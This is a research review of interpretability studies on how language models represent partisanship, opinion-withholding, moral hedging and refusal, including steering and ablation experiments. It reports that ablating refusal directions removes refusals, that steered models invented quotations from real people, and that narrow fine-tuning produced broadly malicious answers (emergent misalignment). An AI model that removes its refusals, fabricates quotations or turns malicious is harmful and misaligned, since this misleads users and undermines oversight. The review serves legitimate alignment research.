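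Tam also steered both models along individual latents on 12 prompts. Steering along the anti-Biden latent made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model wrote that they are designed to promote diversity, equity and inclusion. Steering along the progressive latent made the base model argue for the programmes, but the chat model again described them neutrally. Tam concludes that chat training leaves the partisan structure in place and produces neutrality by "severing the causal pathway from partisan geometry to output generation".

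### Did chat training sever the link?

The narrower spread is the least secure of these findings, mainly because w came from the chat model. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan. They may vary because the base model uses that direction for something else. The finding doesn't depend on a few extreme prompts, though. By the published figures, three prompts (on the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and abortion) account for about 44% of the base model's variance, but its standard deviation would still be about 0.18 without them.

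The prompt format could also have narrowed the spread. The base model continued the unfinished sentences, but the chat model began new ones, such as "The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank". This suggests that Tam gave the chat model its prompts in the usual conversation format, which ends with the same markers every time. If Tam took the activations at the last token, as with the tweets, they came from a different word for each prompt in the base model but from the same marker every time in the chat model. The chat model's activations would then probably vary less along almost any direction. Measuring the spread along some unrelated directions would show whether the narrowing is specific to politics.

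The chat model's average score is also odd. At 0.169 it is more Republican than the average Republican tweet, yet the answers were balanced. Tam attributes 0.114 of the score to where congressional tweets lie along the direction. The latents contribute little, and most of that comes from one that responds to formal, numbered writing on any topic. The 0.114 seems inconsistent with the table, because the average over all the tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080. The figures would fit together if Tam had centred the tweets' scores on zero but not the prompts' scores. The chat model's prompts would then lie about 0.055 to the Republican side of the average tweet, which is much less surprising.

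The five latents' inactivity on the 84 short prompts doesn't show that chat training switched them off, because those prompts contain little partisan rhetoric. The latents are numbered as in Tam's earlier paper, which studied only the chat model, so the autoencoder apparently learned them from that model's activations. This means they do activate in the chat model when it reads partisan tweets. In the base model, they may also activate for reasons unrelated to politics, because the autoencoder was built for a different set of activations.

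The steering experiment is the most direct test of whether partisan representations still affect the output. Tam reports that steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models and takes this as evidence that the chat model's representation still moves while its text stays the same. But adding αd to an activation changes its score by

(x + αd)·w − x·w = α(d·w)

which doesn't depend on x or on the model. The equal shifts follow from arithmetic, so they say nothing about what happens in later layers.

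The difference in the text is evidence, but it concerns only a small part of the partisan direction, w. A push of 6 along the anti-Biden latent moved the score by 1.46, while a push of 6 along w moved it by 12. The push along w would be the best test of the claim, but Tam used it as a control and reports only its scores, not what the chat model wrote.

Tam's earlier paper suggests what it might have written. On 150 contested prompts, Tam shifted the chat model's activations along w by 15% to 30% of their length. When steered left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would mean comprehensive health insurance for every American. When steered right, it wrote that the policy would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for that quotation or for several others that the steered model attributed to real people. Steering also changed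 the answers to some prompts that aren't openly political. When asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

The steering didn't always work as intended. Steering left and steering right both made the model oppose repealing Obamacare, and steering right on enlarging the Supreme Court made it defend the legality of doing so. These answers continue the unfinished sentence, as the base model's do, which suggests that Tam left out the conversation format in the earlier paper. A chat model given bare text may behave more as it did before chat training, so the reversals might be harder to produce in an ordinary conversation.

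"Severed" is therefore too strong. The results support the weaker claim that the chat model answers with balance by default and that pushes along a few narrow latents don't change this. Larger pushes along the whole direction do, at least with bare text. This would fit the basins that Finlayson and colleagues found for refusal, where small disturbances fade and larger ones lead to a different kind of answer, but nobody has looked for such a basin around balanced answers. Both of Tam's papers study the same 8-billion-parameter model, and Tam cautions that other models may work differently.

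### Left and right in other models

There is fairly good evidence that models represent political side along directions in their activations. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed the attention heads of three open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, and found that the models place similar political perspectives closer together. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, shifted models' political positions in several languages with a simple intervention on activations. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) finds that when models are told to answer as liberals or conservatives, representations consistent with the assigned persona form in the second half of the network, roughly where Tam's probe levelled off.

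Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left–right direction mixes up different questions, since a party can be nationalist and still favour left-wing economic policies. They wrote about 10,000 statements on four dimensions (economic, diplomatic, civil and social) and built left–right vectors for each dimension in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, a left-leaning vector from one dimension and a right-leaning vector from another had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 but −0.17 at layer 28, so a vector from an early layer can capture the wrong political leaning.

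They then steered Mistral 7B while it answered a question about whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the model gave a balanced answer, saying that some people think inheritance perpetuates inequality and others see it as a natural right. Steering it to the left made it challenge the idea that inheritance is legitimate. Moderate steering to the right made it support inheritance while urging respect for other opinions, and stronger steering produced "That's absolutely right!" Even stronger steering made the text incoherent.

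The vector that appeared to move the model from balance to a stance may represent agreement at least as much as left–right politics. The question described inheritance as legitimate, so the right-wing answer was also the one that agreed with the question. The incoherent text from the strongest push consists largely of words such as "support", "believe" and "agree", with nothing about markets or property. Hu and colleagues built the vector from the main axis of variation across the statements, and in Mistral 7B, vectors built this way distinguished left from right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A question that described inheritance as illegitimate would have separated agreement from politics.

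Another example from Hu and colleagues comes closest, among these studies, to showing a model withholding a view. They asked Mistral 7B whether raising taxes on the rich would have a positive or negative social impact, and examined it with the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Without steering, the model favoured "positive". When they steered it politically to the right, it favoured negative words until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced them. They infer that the model was about to give an answer such as "This is a subjective question, and I can't provide an answer".

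If so, the model represented a side and something later overrode it. They take this as a sign that models' outputs don't always reflect their internal states. The result comes from one prompt in one model, though, and the logit lens only approximates what the earlier layers represent. The steering may also have caused the deflection by pushing the model towards an answer that conflicted with its usual one.

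Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Kabir steered two chat models towards conservative answers on 126 political prompts. Gemma 2 9B gave more conservative answers, but Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam studied, mostly gave more refusals. Llama also often refused when Kabir told it to answer as a conservative, especially on socially contentious topics. Kabir counted any response in which the model gave no answer as a refusal, so some refusals may have been balanced responses to a question that required a choice.

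Kabir proposes that Llama refuses to argue from a conservative perspective because it lacks the internal representations it needs to do so. Using sparse autoencoders, Kabir found that an average prompt activated 7.3 times as many latents in Gemma as in Llama. Ablating a small set of political latents in Gemma also made it refuse more, whereas ablating a refusal direction makes a model refuse less.

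However, the comparison of latents is weak evidence, because the number that fire depends on how each autoencoder was built as well as on the model, and the Llama autoencoder was trained on the base version. Tam's results also count against a shortage of representations in Llama. A probe predicted party from its activations very accurately, and steering along w made it write conservative text about Medicare. Llama's harm training may instead cover some conservative positions on contentious topics, so that steering towards them triggers an ordinary harm refusal. Checking whether steering also activates the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues describe would test this explanation.

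### Taking a side and choosing which one

Nearly all of these directions come from contrasting left with right, and a contrast of that kind can't reveal what makes a model take a side at all. Suppose that, on the same set of questions, balanced answers have the average activation B. Suppose also that taking any side adds a component u, and that the choice of side adds a component v to the right or subtracts it to the left. The averages for left and right answers are then

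L = B + u − v
R = B + u + v

Subtracting one from the other gives R − L = 2v, and u disappears. To find u, one needs balanced answers as well:

(L + R)/2 − B = u

For example, let the first coordinate stand for side and the second for commitment. If left answers average (−1, 1), right answers (1, 1) and balanced answers (0, 0), the left–right contrast v is (2, 0), which has no commitment component. If u is the commitment direction, a vector for opinion-withholding would be −u. Comparing opinion-withholding with refusal would require the cosine between −u and a refusal direction, and the cosine between v and a refusal direction would be of little use.

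There may be no separate direction u for balance. Balance could be the middle of the left–right direction, and a model would take a side whenever its activations moved far enough from the centre. Steering results such as Hu and colleagues' inheritance example fit this explanation, since steering the model only to the left or right produced a committed answer.

Some of Tam's results fit less well with the idea that position along w decides whether the model takes a side. The chat model gave balanced answers to prompts with partisan scores from −0.011 to 0.388, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweet. If the idea were right, one would expect the prompts at the far end to produce partisan answers. Tam also ablated w, which should bring the model to the middle of that direction. The model then gave a balanced answer about the minimum wage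 and a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisan information may also lie along other directions or re-emerge in later layers, so the ablation doesn't rule out the idea.

Differences between question formats also suggest that the side a model favours is separate from whether it commits to a side. Many studies report that chat models lean left, but Tam points out that these studies typically use questionnaires that force the model to agree or disagree. When Tam used open-ended prompts that allowed a balanced answer, the model gave one. A model can thus have a consistent leaning and a habit of not volunteering it. This evidence is only behavioural, so the leaning and the habit could still depend on the same components.

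The nearest thing to a measured u comes from work on flattery. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a steering vector meant to stop a model from agreeing with users too readily. The experiment presented both sides of each issue, since a model that agrees with everyone would agree with both. On opinions where the model had no strong preference, steering cut agreement with one side by 92% and with the other by 75%. It also cut agreement with correct factual claims by 20%. The vector therefore doesn't depend on which side the user takes, and u shouldn't either. But the vector represents whether to agree with a user, not whether to commit to a view. A model that stops agreeing might give a balanced answer or argue for the opposite view, and the rate of agreement doesn't distinguish between these.

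Other candidates mix commitment with something else. García-Ferrero and colleagues' vector groups balanced answers with committed ones, and Itai and colleagues' directions concern whether to answer at all. No study appears to have contrasted balanced and committed answers to the same political questions, which is needed to isolate u.

Nogueira and colleagues' transcripts contain much of the data needed to compare neutral answers with opinionated ones inside a model. For many topics, the same assistant gave a neutral answer early on and later took opposite sides with users who argued for opposite sides. Researchers could run the open-weight assistants' transcripts back through those models, average the activations for the neutral answers and for the opinionated ones, and take the difference. The early and late answers also differ in how much pressure the user had applied, so the resulting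 direction would partly represent giving in to a user. Transcripts in which the assistant stayed neutral to the end would help separate giving in from taking a side.

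## Is moral hedging represented as refusal, as uncertainty or as something else?

If a user asks a model about lying to a dying father and the model only explains why people disagree, at least three different internal processes could have produced that answer. Steering and ablation should affect each one differently.

Moral hedging could be mild refusal, in which the model starts to decline, but too weakly to say "I can't help with that", and gives a noncommittal answer instead. If so, ablating the refusal direction should make the model give a verdict on the lie. Adding a little of that direction should turn verdicts into hedges, and adding more should turn hedges into refusals.

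Moral hedging could instead be an expression of uncertainty, like "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1987" in answer to a factual question. If so, a direction found by contrasting doubtful with confident answers to factual questions should also control moral hedging, and subtracting it should make the model commit to a moral position.

Moral hedging could also be a style of balanced exposition that a model uses for any question with two sides. If so, a direction for that style should work on any topic. Subtracting it should make the model commit to an answer about the dying father and also about whether to rent or buy a home, and adding it should produce pros and cons where the model would normally just answer.

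The three explanations can all be true at once. For example, a model might use the balanced format because it is uncertain. Different hedges may also have different causes.

### Hedging on questions with an agreed answer

A model that presents both sides of the euthanasia debate may only be reporting that thoughtful people disagree, so its answer doesn't show whether it hedges out of habit. Javed and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about human rights. They wrote 23 questions from articles 2 to 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a given group should have the right to be free from slavery, to seek asylum or to own property. They asked each question about the people of 194 states and about 11 stateless peoples, such as the Kurds, the Rohingya and the Catalans.

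The declaration has broad international agreement, so the expected answer is always a plain "yes". Only the group changes between questions. Doubt about whether slavery is wrong can't depend on who the slaves are, so if hedging varies with the group, doubt about the principle doesn't explain it. Doubt about facts could still explain it, particularly for the right of return, where it can be unclear which state a displaced people should return to.

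Besides hedging, they measured non-affirmation, meaning that the answer doesn't amount to a "yes". Two language models rated every answer, and an answer counted only if both agreed. The table gives the share of groups for which each model did these things at least once in the 23 questions:

| Model | Hedged | Did not affirm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
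| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 27.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged most and was among the most reliable at affirming. For at least 26% of the groups, it affirmed every right but still brought in an opposing view at least once. These answers meet Javed and colleagues' definition of hedging, but most of them give a verdict, so they are borderline cases if moral hedging means failing to commit. They also don't fit well with mild refusal, because a model that is starting to decline should stop saying "yes" first.

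No model hedged on torture or slavery, the most harmful subjects in the set. On average, models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and they also hedged a lot on property, protest and displacement. Hedging therefore seems to increase with how politically contested a right is, rather than with how much harm the question mentions. This is evidence against a link with the harmfulness representation that Zhao and colleagues found. It is weaker evidence about the refusal representation, which a model could also activate for contested questions.

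#### How much did the group matter?

Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models, and that the group's identity predicted hedging better than its level of conflict, its statelessness or its wealth. Only the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly strong. They measure the strength of each association with Cramér's V, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

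V = √(χ²/n)

Here n is the number of answers, 4,738 per model. If the group made no difference, χ² would average about 205, roughly the number of groups, and V would be about √(205/4,738) = 0.21. The published values are 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.20 to 0.24 for the other six models, so those six are at or only slightly above chance level. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published V matches a total of six hedged answers, two of them about the same group, which is very little evidence.

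The chance level of V rises with the number of categories. It is about 0.07 for the 23 questions and lower for the few conflict levels, so comparing raw values favours identity as the explanation. In GPT-4.1, V was 0.23 for the group and 0.14 for the question, but the question mattered more relative to chance.

Hedging also depended on wording. When Javed and colleagues began the question with "Given their history", hedging rose in every model, and it then depended significantly on the group in all seven. Asking whether a group should be *denied* a right had mixed effects, and some models responded with a firmer endorsement. Prompting a model to discuss history also prompts it to discuss disputes, so the rise in hedging fits the idea that hedging is exposition. It fits expressed uncertainty almost as well, since a disputed history may make a model more uncertain.

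#### Steering away from the group

Javed and colleagues then tried to reduce hedging and non-affirmation in Mistral 7B, the only one of the seven models whose activations they could edit. They tested steering against the representation of the group, steering towards "fairness", and doing both at once. They also tried orthogonalization, which removes the group's direction entirely, much as ablation does.

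Steering against the group improved all the measures on average across groups, and combining it with fairness steering worked about as well. Orthogonalization gave worse results than no intervention. It also left the model unable to name the capitals of some of the 20 countries tested, while steering against the group did not. Removing a group's direction may also remove the model's information about whom the question concerns, much as Frank's political ablation damaged Qwen3 8B's knowledge of events.

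Much of the reported improvement is in the tenth of cases that did worst before steering. If the model's answers vary between runs, some of those cases would probably have improved without steering, so the gains may be overstated. Hedging was also fairly rare in Mistral to begin with.

More importantly, these interventions targeted what triggers the hedging rather than the hedging itself. If a model hedges because it recognises a contested group, weakening its representation of the group should reduce hedging whether the model represents hedging as refusal, as uncertainty or as something else. Javed and colleagues did not build a hedging direction or ablate a refusal direction.

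### Doubt as a direction

The best evidence that a direction controls expressed uncertainty comes from factual questions. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when one asks the same question repeatedly. Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt the wording conveys. For a claim P, an answer U and a context C, they define it as

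VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr is the probability that a listener would give to P after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher VU than "Bournemouth".

In one study, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered trivia questions, and another language model scored the doubt in each answer. The difference in mean activations between the questions with the most and least doubtful answers gave a direction for verbal uncertainty. Directions from three sets of trivia questions were very similar in the middle and later layers. Steering along the direction made the models express more uncertainty, and steering against it made them express less. A direction from one set also worked on the other two.

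They then used the direction to correct overconfidence, adding more of it when a model's answers varied widely but sounded sure. In Llama, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average. Random vectors also lowered the rate, from 40.2% to 35.2% on one set of questions, where the uncertainty direction lowered it to 26.2%. On another set, the two did almost equally well (20.1% and 19.0%, from 23.3%).

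The correction also raised the average share of questions the models declined to answer, from 19.1% to 27.9% in Llama and from 7.8% to 21.2% in Mistral. This could mean that "maybe" and "I don't know" lie along one line, with abstention at the far end, just as moral hedging and refusal would under the mild-refusal hypothesis. But the uncertain answers used to find the direction may have included many abstentions, because Ji and colleagues note that doubtful answers that aren't abstentions are rare in the models' normal output. The direction could then be partly an abstention direction. They also did not compare it with a refusal direction for harmful requests.

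It is not known whether this direction controls moral hedging, because Ji and colleagues used only short factual questions and list ethical dilemmas and controversial topics as future work. Itai and colleagues' abstention directions also cover only two kinds of doubt, missing knowledge and ambiguity.

The definition of VU would only partly carry over to moral questions. Suppose P is "lying to him would be wrong". A listener who hears "I'm not sure it would be wrong" and one who hears a neat survey of both sides may come away equally undecided, so VU is high in both cases, but only the first answer expresses the model's own doubt. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has the same problem because it rates hedging on a single scale from 1 to 5 that combines opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty. Its score therefore can't help distinguish uncertainty from balanced exposition.

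Semantic uncertainty better distinguishes habitual hedging from wavering. Ji and colleagues measure it by grouping sampled answers by meaning and computing the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. A model that condemns a lie in half its answers and excuses it in the other half has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. A model that gives the same balanced survey every time has an entropy of 0, so its hedging would look more like a habit than wavering.

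### Which verdict, or whether to give one?

Several recent studies probe or steer moral judgement directly. Nearly all measure which verdict a model prefers or how it reasons, and they give it little or no opportunity to hedge.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran the largest study, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child, and had 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters complete sentences like "... is morally". Other pairs called for judgements of prudence, manners, taste or evidence. Five annotators rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

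In each model, copying the output of ten attention heads from one phrase into the other shifted the moral answer. These heads contribute to judgement in general. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing the heads reduced a model's preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and other norms. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. One direction also shifted moral, other normative and purely descriptive judgements in all 14 models.

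However, the score compares approving words with disapproving ones, so it doesn't show whether a model would give a verdict at all. If a model gives "justified" a probability of 0.6 and "wrong" a probability of 0.3, the log of their ratio is 0.69. If the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, with most of the rest on openings such as "a complex question", the log ratio would be the same, but the model would almost always hedge. Liga and colleagues also gave all the models, including the chat models, plain text without the conversation format, and models may hedge mainly in conversation.

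Their result is still relevant to the format hypothesis. If models judge a theft and a rude remark with the same components, they may also hedge on both with the same components, and moral hedging would then be one case of a general habit. This is an inference from how models reach verdicts, and they may withhold verdicts differently.

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards either Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, or utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each steering vector by contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction to give a decision and reasons. A separate model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for each framework.

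Telling a model in words to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, for a combined shift of 0.75 to 1. The two steering vectors had almost identical effects on the scores and sometimes produced the same answer word for word. The part that distinguished them made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 for vectors of equal length. The part they shared was mostly a request to apply some framework.

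The experiment did not measure commitment, since every prompt asked for a decision and the scores ignored which decision the model reached. But it shows how a shared baseline could mislead a study of hedging. Vectors for "present both sides" and "express your doubts", each built by contrast with the same neutral instruction, could be similar merely because both represent a special request about how to answer. Xu and Sun also found that vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone moved answers toward those tones, so the method can separate some styles.

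Two smaller results also leave open how models represent moral hedging. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steers how much context affects a model's choice between two fixed actions, one of which breaks a rule such as "Do not kill". *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) derives its steering vector from the contrast between stable and unstable moral reasoning, but stable reasoning can still end without a verdict. The paper also describes its main effect, a mean reduction of 6.7%, as noisy.

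*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) offers a hint about where hedging might begin. It trains a probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and finds that the probe directions overlap somewhat, with an average cosine of 0.26. Directions for dilemmas that set two concerns against each other are built partly from the directions for those concerns, but most of their variance is specific to the conflict. The paper concludes that models represent the tension itself rather than a settled judgement. This representation could lead a model to hedge, whether through refusal, uncertainty or response format.

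### Balance as a format

Language models do have directions for styles of writing. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (*When Steering Shifts Discourse*, 2026) built vectors for formality, depth of reasoning, technical vocabulary, context, evaluative language and repetition in three chat models. They used these vectors to undo unwanted changes in style, reversing about 78% of them while keeping the intended behaviour in about 93% of the answers. Tam's autoencoder latent for formal, numbered writing responds on any topic, which also suggests that models represent form partly apart from content.

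The 15 style features that Adarsh and colleagues scored also included presenting alternative options, the closest of them to a balanced answer, but they did not build a vector for it. So there is fair evidence that a format direction for balance could exist, but not that moral hedging follows one.

They also steered the models towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or condoning physical force, and compared the style of the answers before and after. Style changed significantly in 424 of 495 tests, and the steered answers were more ambiguous and more contradictory. A vaguer answer may look like a hedge, so the control with equally disruptive vectors is particularly important when testing the mild-refusal hypothesis.

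### The nearest comparison with refusal

No published study was found that compares a moral-hedging direction with a refusal direction. The closest, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), compares refusal with moral judgement. The judgement direction is the difference between the mean activations just before an approving verdict and just before a disapproving one. The refusal direction comes from the same position, the last token before the answer.

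The cosine between the directions for the two decisions was 0.10 in OLMo 3 7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the decisions are separate, cleanly in OLMo and Llama and marginally in Qwen. The low cosines are weaker evidence of separation than they appear, because the activations at that token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In OLMo, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of around 1/√15, or 0.26, and a cosine of 0.10 or less would occur by chance in roughly three cases out of ten. The results show no sign of overlap, but they don't show that the model actively keeps the two decisions apart.

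Even a reliable cosine similarity here would not settle how models represent hedging. A model commits to a position whether it approves or disapproves, so the contrast between those verdicts does not capture the difference between committing and hedging. The left–right contrast has the same limitation for political answers.

In OLMo, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and barely changed the accuracy of the model's moral judgements (75% before, 73% after). In Llama, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%.

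Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to what each model's refusal decision depends on. He copied part of the activations from one request into a matched request with the opposite moral verdict, and measured how much of the full effect this reproduced. In OLMo, copying 16 dimensions of moral content reproduced 66% of the effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, about as much as a single harm direction did. In Llama, copying moral content reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal, so refusal in Llama seems to draw broadly on moral content. The OLMo result is based on 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty range for an overall measure of the gap between judgement and refusal included zero.

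A drop in accuracy could mean that Llama gave more wrong verdicts or that it gave fewer verdicts. The mild-refusal hypothesis predicts more verdicts after ablation, so if the scoring counted hedges as errors, accuracy should have risen in a model that hedged often. It rose in neither model, but this is only slight evidence against the hypothesis because Reblitz-Richardson doesn't report how often the models hedged before ablation.

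The Llama result suggests that removing refusals can disturb how some models answer moral questions, even when the refusal and judgement directions have a cosine near zero. The effect on hedging may also differ between models, so a test on OLMo alone could miss it.

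## Could a general persona trait link all three behaviours?

Language models could represent refusal, opinion-withholding and moral hedging as quite different directions, and the three could still be linked if they all express one character trait. A cautious person may turn down a risky favour, keep quiet about politics at work and avoid judging a friend's divorce, though these acts have little else in common. On this hypothesis, training a model to be reticent about politics strengthens a general trait, such as caution or being noncommittal. That trait would also affect how the model answers moral questions, such as whether to lie to a dying father, and perhaps how often it refuses requests.

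Suppose the unit vector t represents the trait, and the directions r, o and m for refusal, opinion-withholding and moral hedging have cosines a, b and c with it. If the three have nothing else in common, then

r·o = ab, o·m = bc, r·m = ac

If a, b and c are all 0.5, each pair of behaviours has a cosine of only 0.25. Training that shifted a model by 10 units along o would shift it by 5 along t, and by 2.5 along r and m. So the behaviours could share a trait even if the cosines between them are low. Moderate cosines wouldn't establish a shared trait, because some choice of a, b and c can usually match three measured cosines. A fourth behaviour, with direction q, would make the idea testable, since (r·o)(m·q) would have to equal (r·m)(o·q) if the idea were right.

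### How persona vectors are made and used

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. The standard recipe comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which covered seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, apathy, humour, optimism and impoliteness. For a noncommittal trait, the recipe would go like this:

1. The experimenter describes the trait in a sentence or two. In Feng, Zhao and colleagues' *PERSONA* (2026), a language model then turns such a description into opposing system prompts, test questions and a scoring guide. One prompt might tell the model never to come down on a side, and the other to always give a clear verdict.
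2. The model answers the same questions under both prompts. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the recipe closely, uses 20 questions per trait.
3. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100. The experimenter keeps only those that score at least 50 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence.
4. The experimenter averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and takes the difference in means:

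v = mean(x on noncommittal answers) − mean(x on committed answers)

A persona vector is computed from the model's activations over its answer, unlike Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so it represents how the model writes when it has the trait.

The vector has three uses. To monitor a trait, one computes x·v as the model writes. To steer, one adds αv. To see what fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) has changed, one runs the model on the same prompts before and after and computes

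s = (mean x after − mean x before)·v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (1, 2) to (2, 2.5), then s = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. A positive s on prompts unrelated to the training data means training moved the model's general character towards the trait. If the reticence hypothesis is right, s should be positive on non-political questions after training on political ones.

Steering can probably control a noncommittal trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with prompting it. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures, which takes knowledge as well as disposition, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. However, directions for related traits often overlap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work that found that directions for the "Big Five" personality traits depend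 on one another, and other work that found them better at detecting personality than at changing it. A vector for caution might therefore also contain some conscientiousness or agreeableness.

The existence of a vector is weak evidence that a model has the trait. In the widest survey so far, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the method failed for only a handful of the 106 combinations. We would expect this from models that follow instructions, because if a model can act noncommittal when told to, the subtraction will produce a vector whether or not anything similar operates without the instruction. Xu and Sun's vectors for rival ethical theories were interchangeable, so a vector's label can be a poor guide to what it represents.

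One of the failures suggests a difficulty in extracting a vector for reticence. gpt-oss-20b refused to act evil, which left Zeng and colleagues with no positive examples, so they used a vector from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to comply with nearly anything. With reticence, the problem would be the negative examples. A model trained to withhold political opinions may keep doing so when told to give clear verdicts, and the scoring step would then discard those answers. The resulting vector would come mostly from questions on which the model would have given a clear verdict anyway.

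### Is reticence part of the assistant's character?

Reticence might already belong to the character that chat training gives a model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, answering 240 questions under five system prompts per role. They averaged the activations on the answers that stayed in role and looked for the main axis along which the roles differ. It was much the same in all three models, with roles like evaluator and reviewer at one end and roles like bard and ghost at the other. The models' ordinary answers lay close to the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

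A = mean(x on ordinary answers) − mean(x on role-played answers)

Some of their results suggest that the default character doesn't take up causes. Of 240 traits, those closest to it included "calm" and "moderate" in Gemma and "diplomatic" in Llama. "Zealot" was among the five roles least like the default in both models. They also simulated long conversations to see which messages pull a model away from the Assistant end. One of their examples is a user's complaint that the model is "still hedging, still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine".

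These are only hints, since a diplomatic person can still give a verdict, and the complaint about hedging is one of a group of messages that press a model to reflect on its own processes. The way the axis was built may also have put some reticence into it. Many of the questions ask for a view, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Role-played answers were included only if the model never mentioned being an AI. Ordinary answers were not filtered this way, so any that began "As an AI, I don't have opinions" would count towards the Assistant end. The axis would then partly represent withholding a view, even if reticence had no deeper tie to the rest of the character.

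Steering experiments provide little evidence that reticence is central to the axis. Lu and colleagues gave the models 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a harmful question. Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Without steering, it suggested cyberattacks. With steering, it suggested boycotts, without refusing or presenting both sides.

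When Lu and colleagues also steered base models along the axis, sentences that began "My job is to" more often described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant. They infer that the assistant character inherits much from helpful human roles. People in those jobs often keep their own politics out of their work, so the assistant might have inherited that reticence too, though this is only a guess.

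The three traits related to reticence in Zeng and colleagues' survey behave differently. They call a trait "natural" if a model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and gains no more than 10 points when steered. In questions to a clinician, epistemic humility (being open about uncertainty and limits) was natural in both models, while over-referral (passing every judgement on to someone else) was natural in neither. Assertiveness, whose low end they describe as "hesitant, noncommittal, overuses caveats", appears to be steerable in Qwen3 8B, meaning that the model isn't especially decisive by default but becomes more so when steered. What is loosely called caution therefore seems to be several traits, only some of which are part of the default.

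The effects of assertiveness also varied widely from prompt to prompt, making it one of the five most uneven of the 22 traits for which Zeng and colleagues kept detailed scores. If a single trait controlled commitment on every topic, one would expect more consistent effects. They didn't systematically steer in the negative direction, so the effect of making a model more noncommittal remains untested.

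### The parallel with emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. In *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples for eight selected questions and 6% for a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The content was nearly identical, so the broader change in behaviour seems to have depended on what the data implied about the writer.

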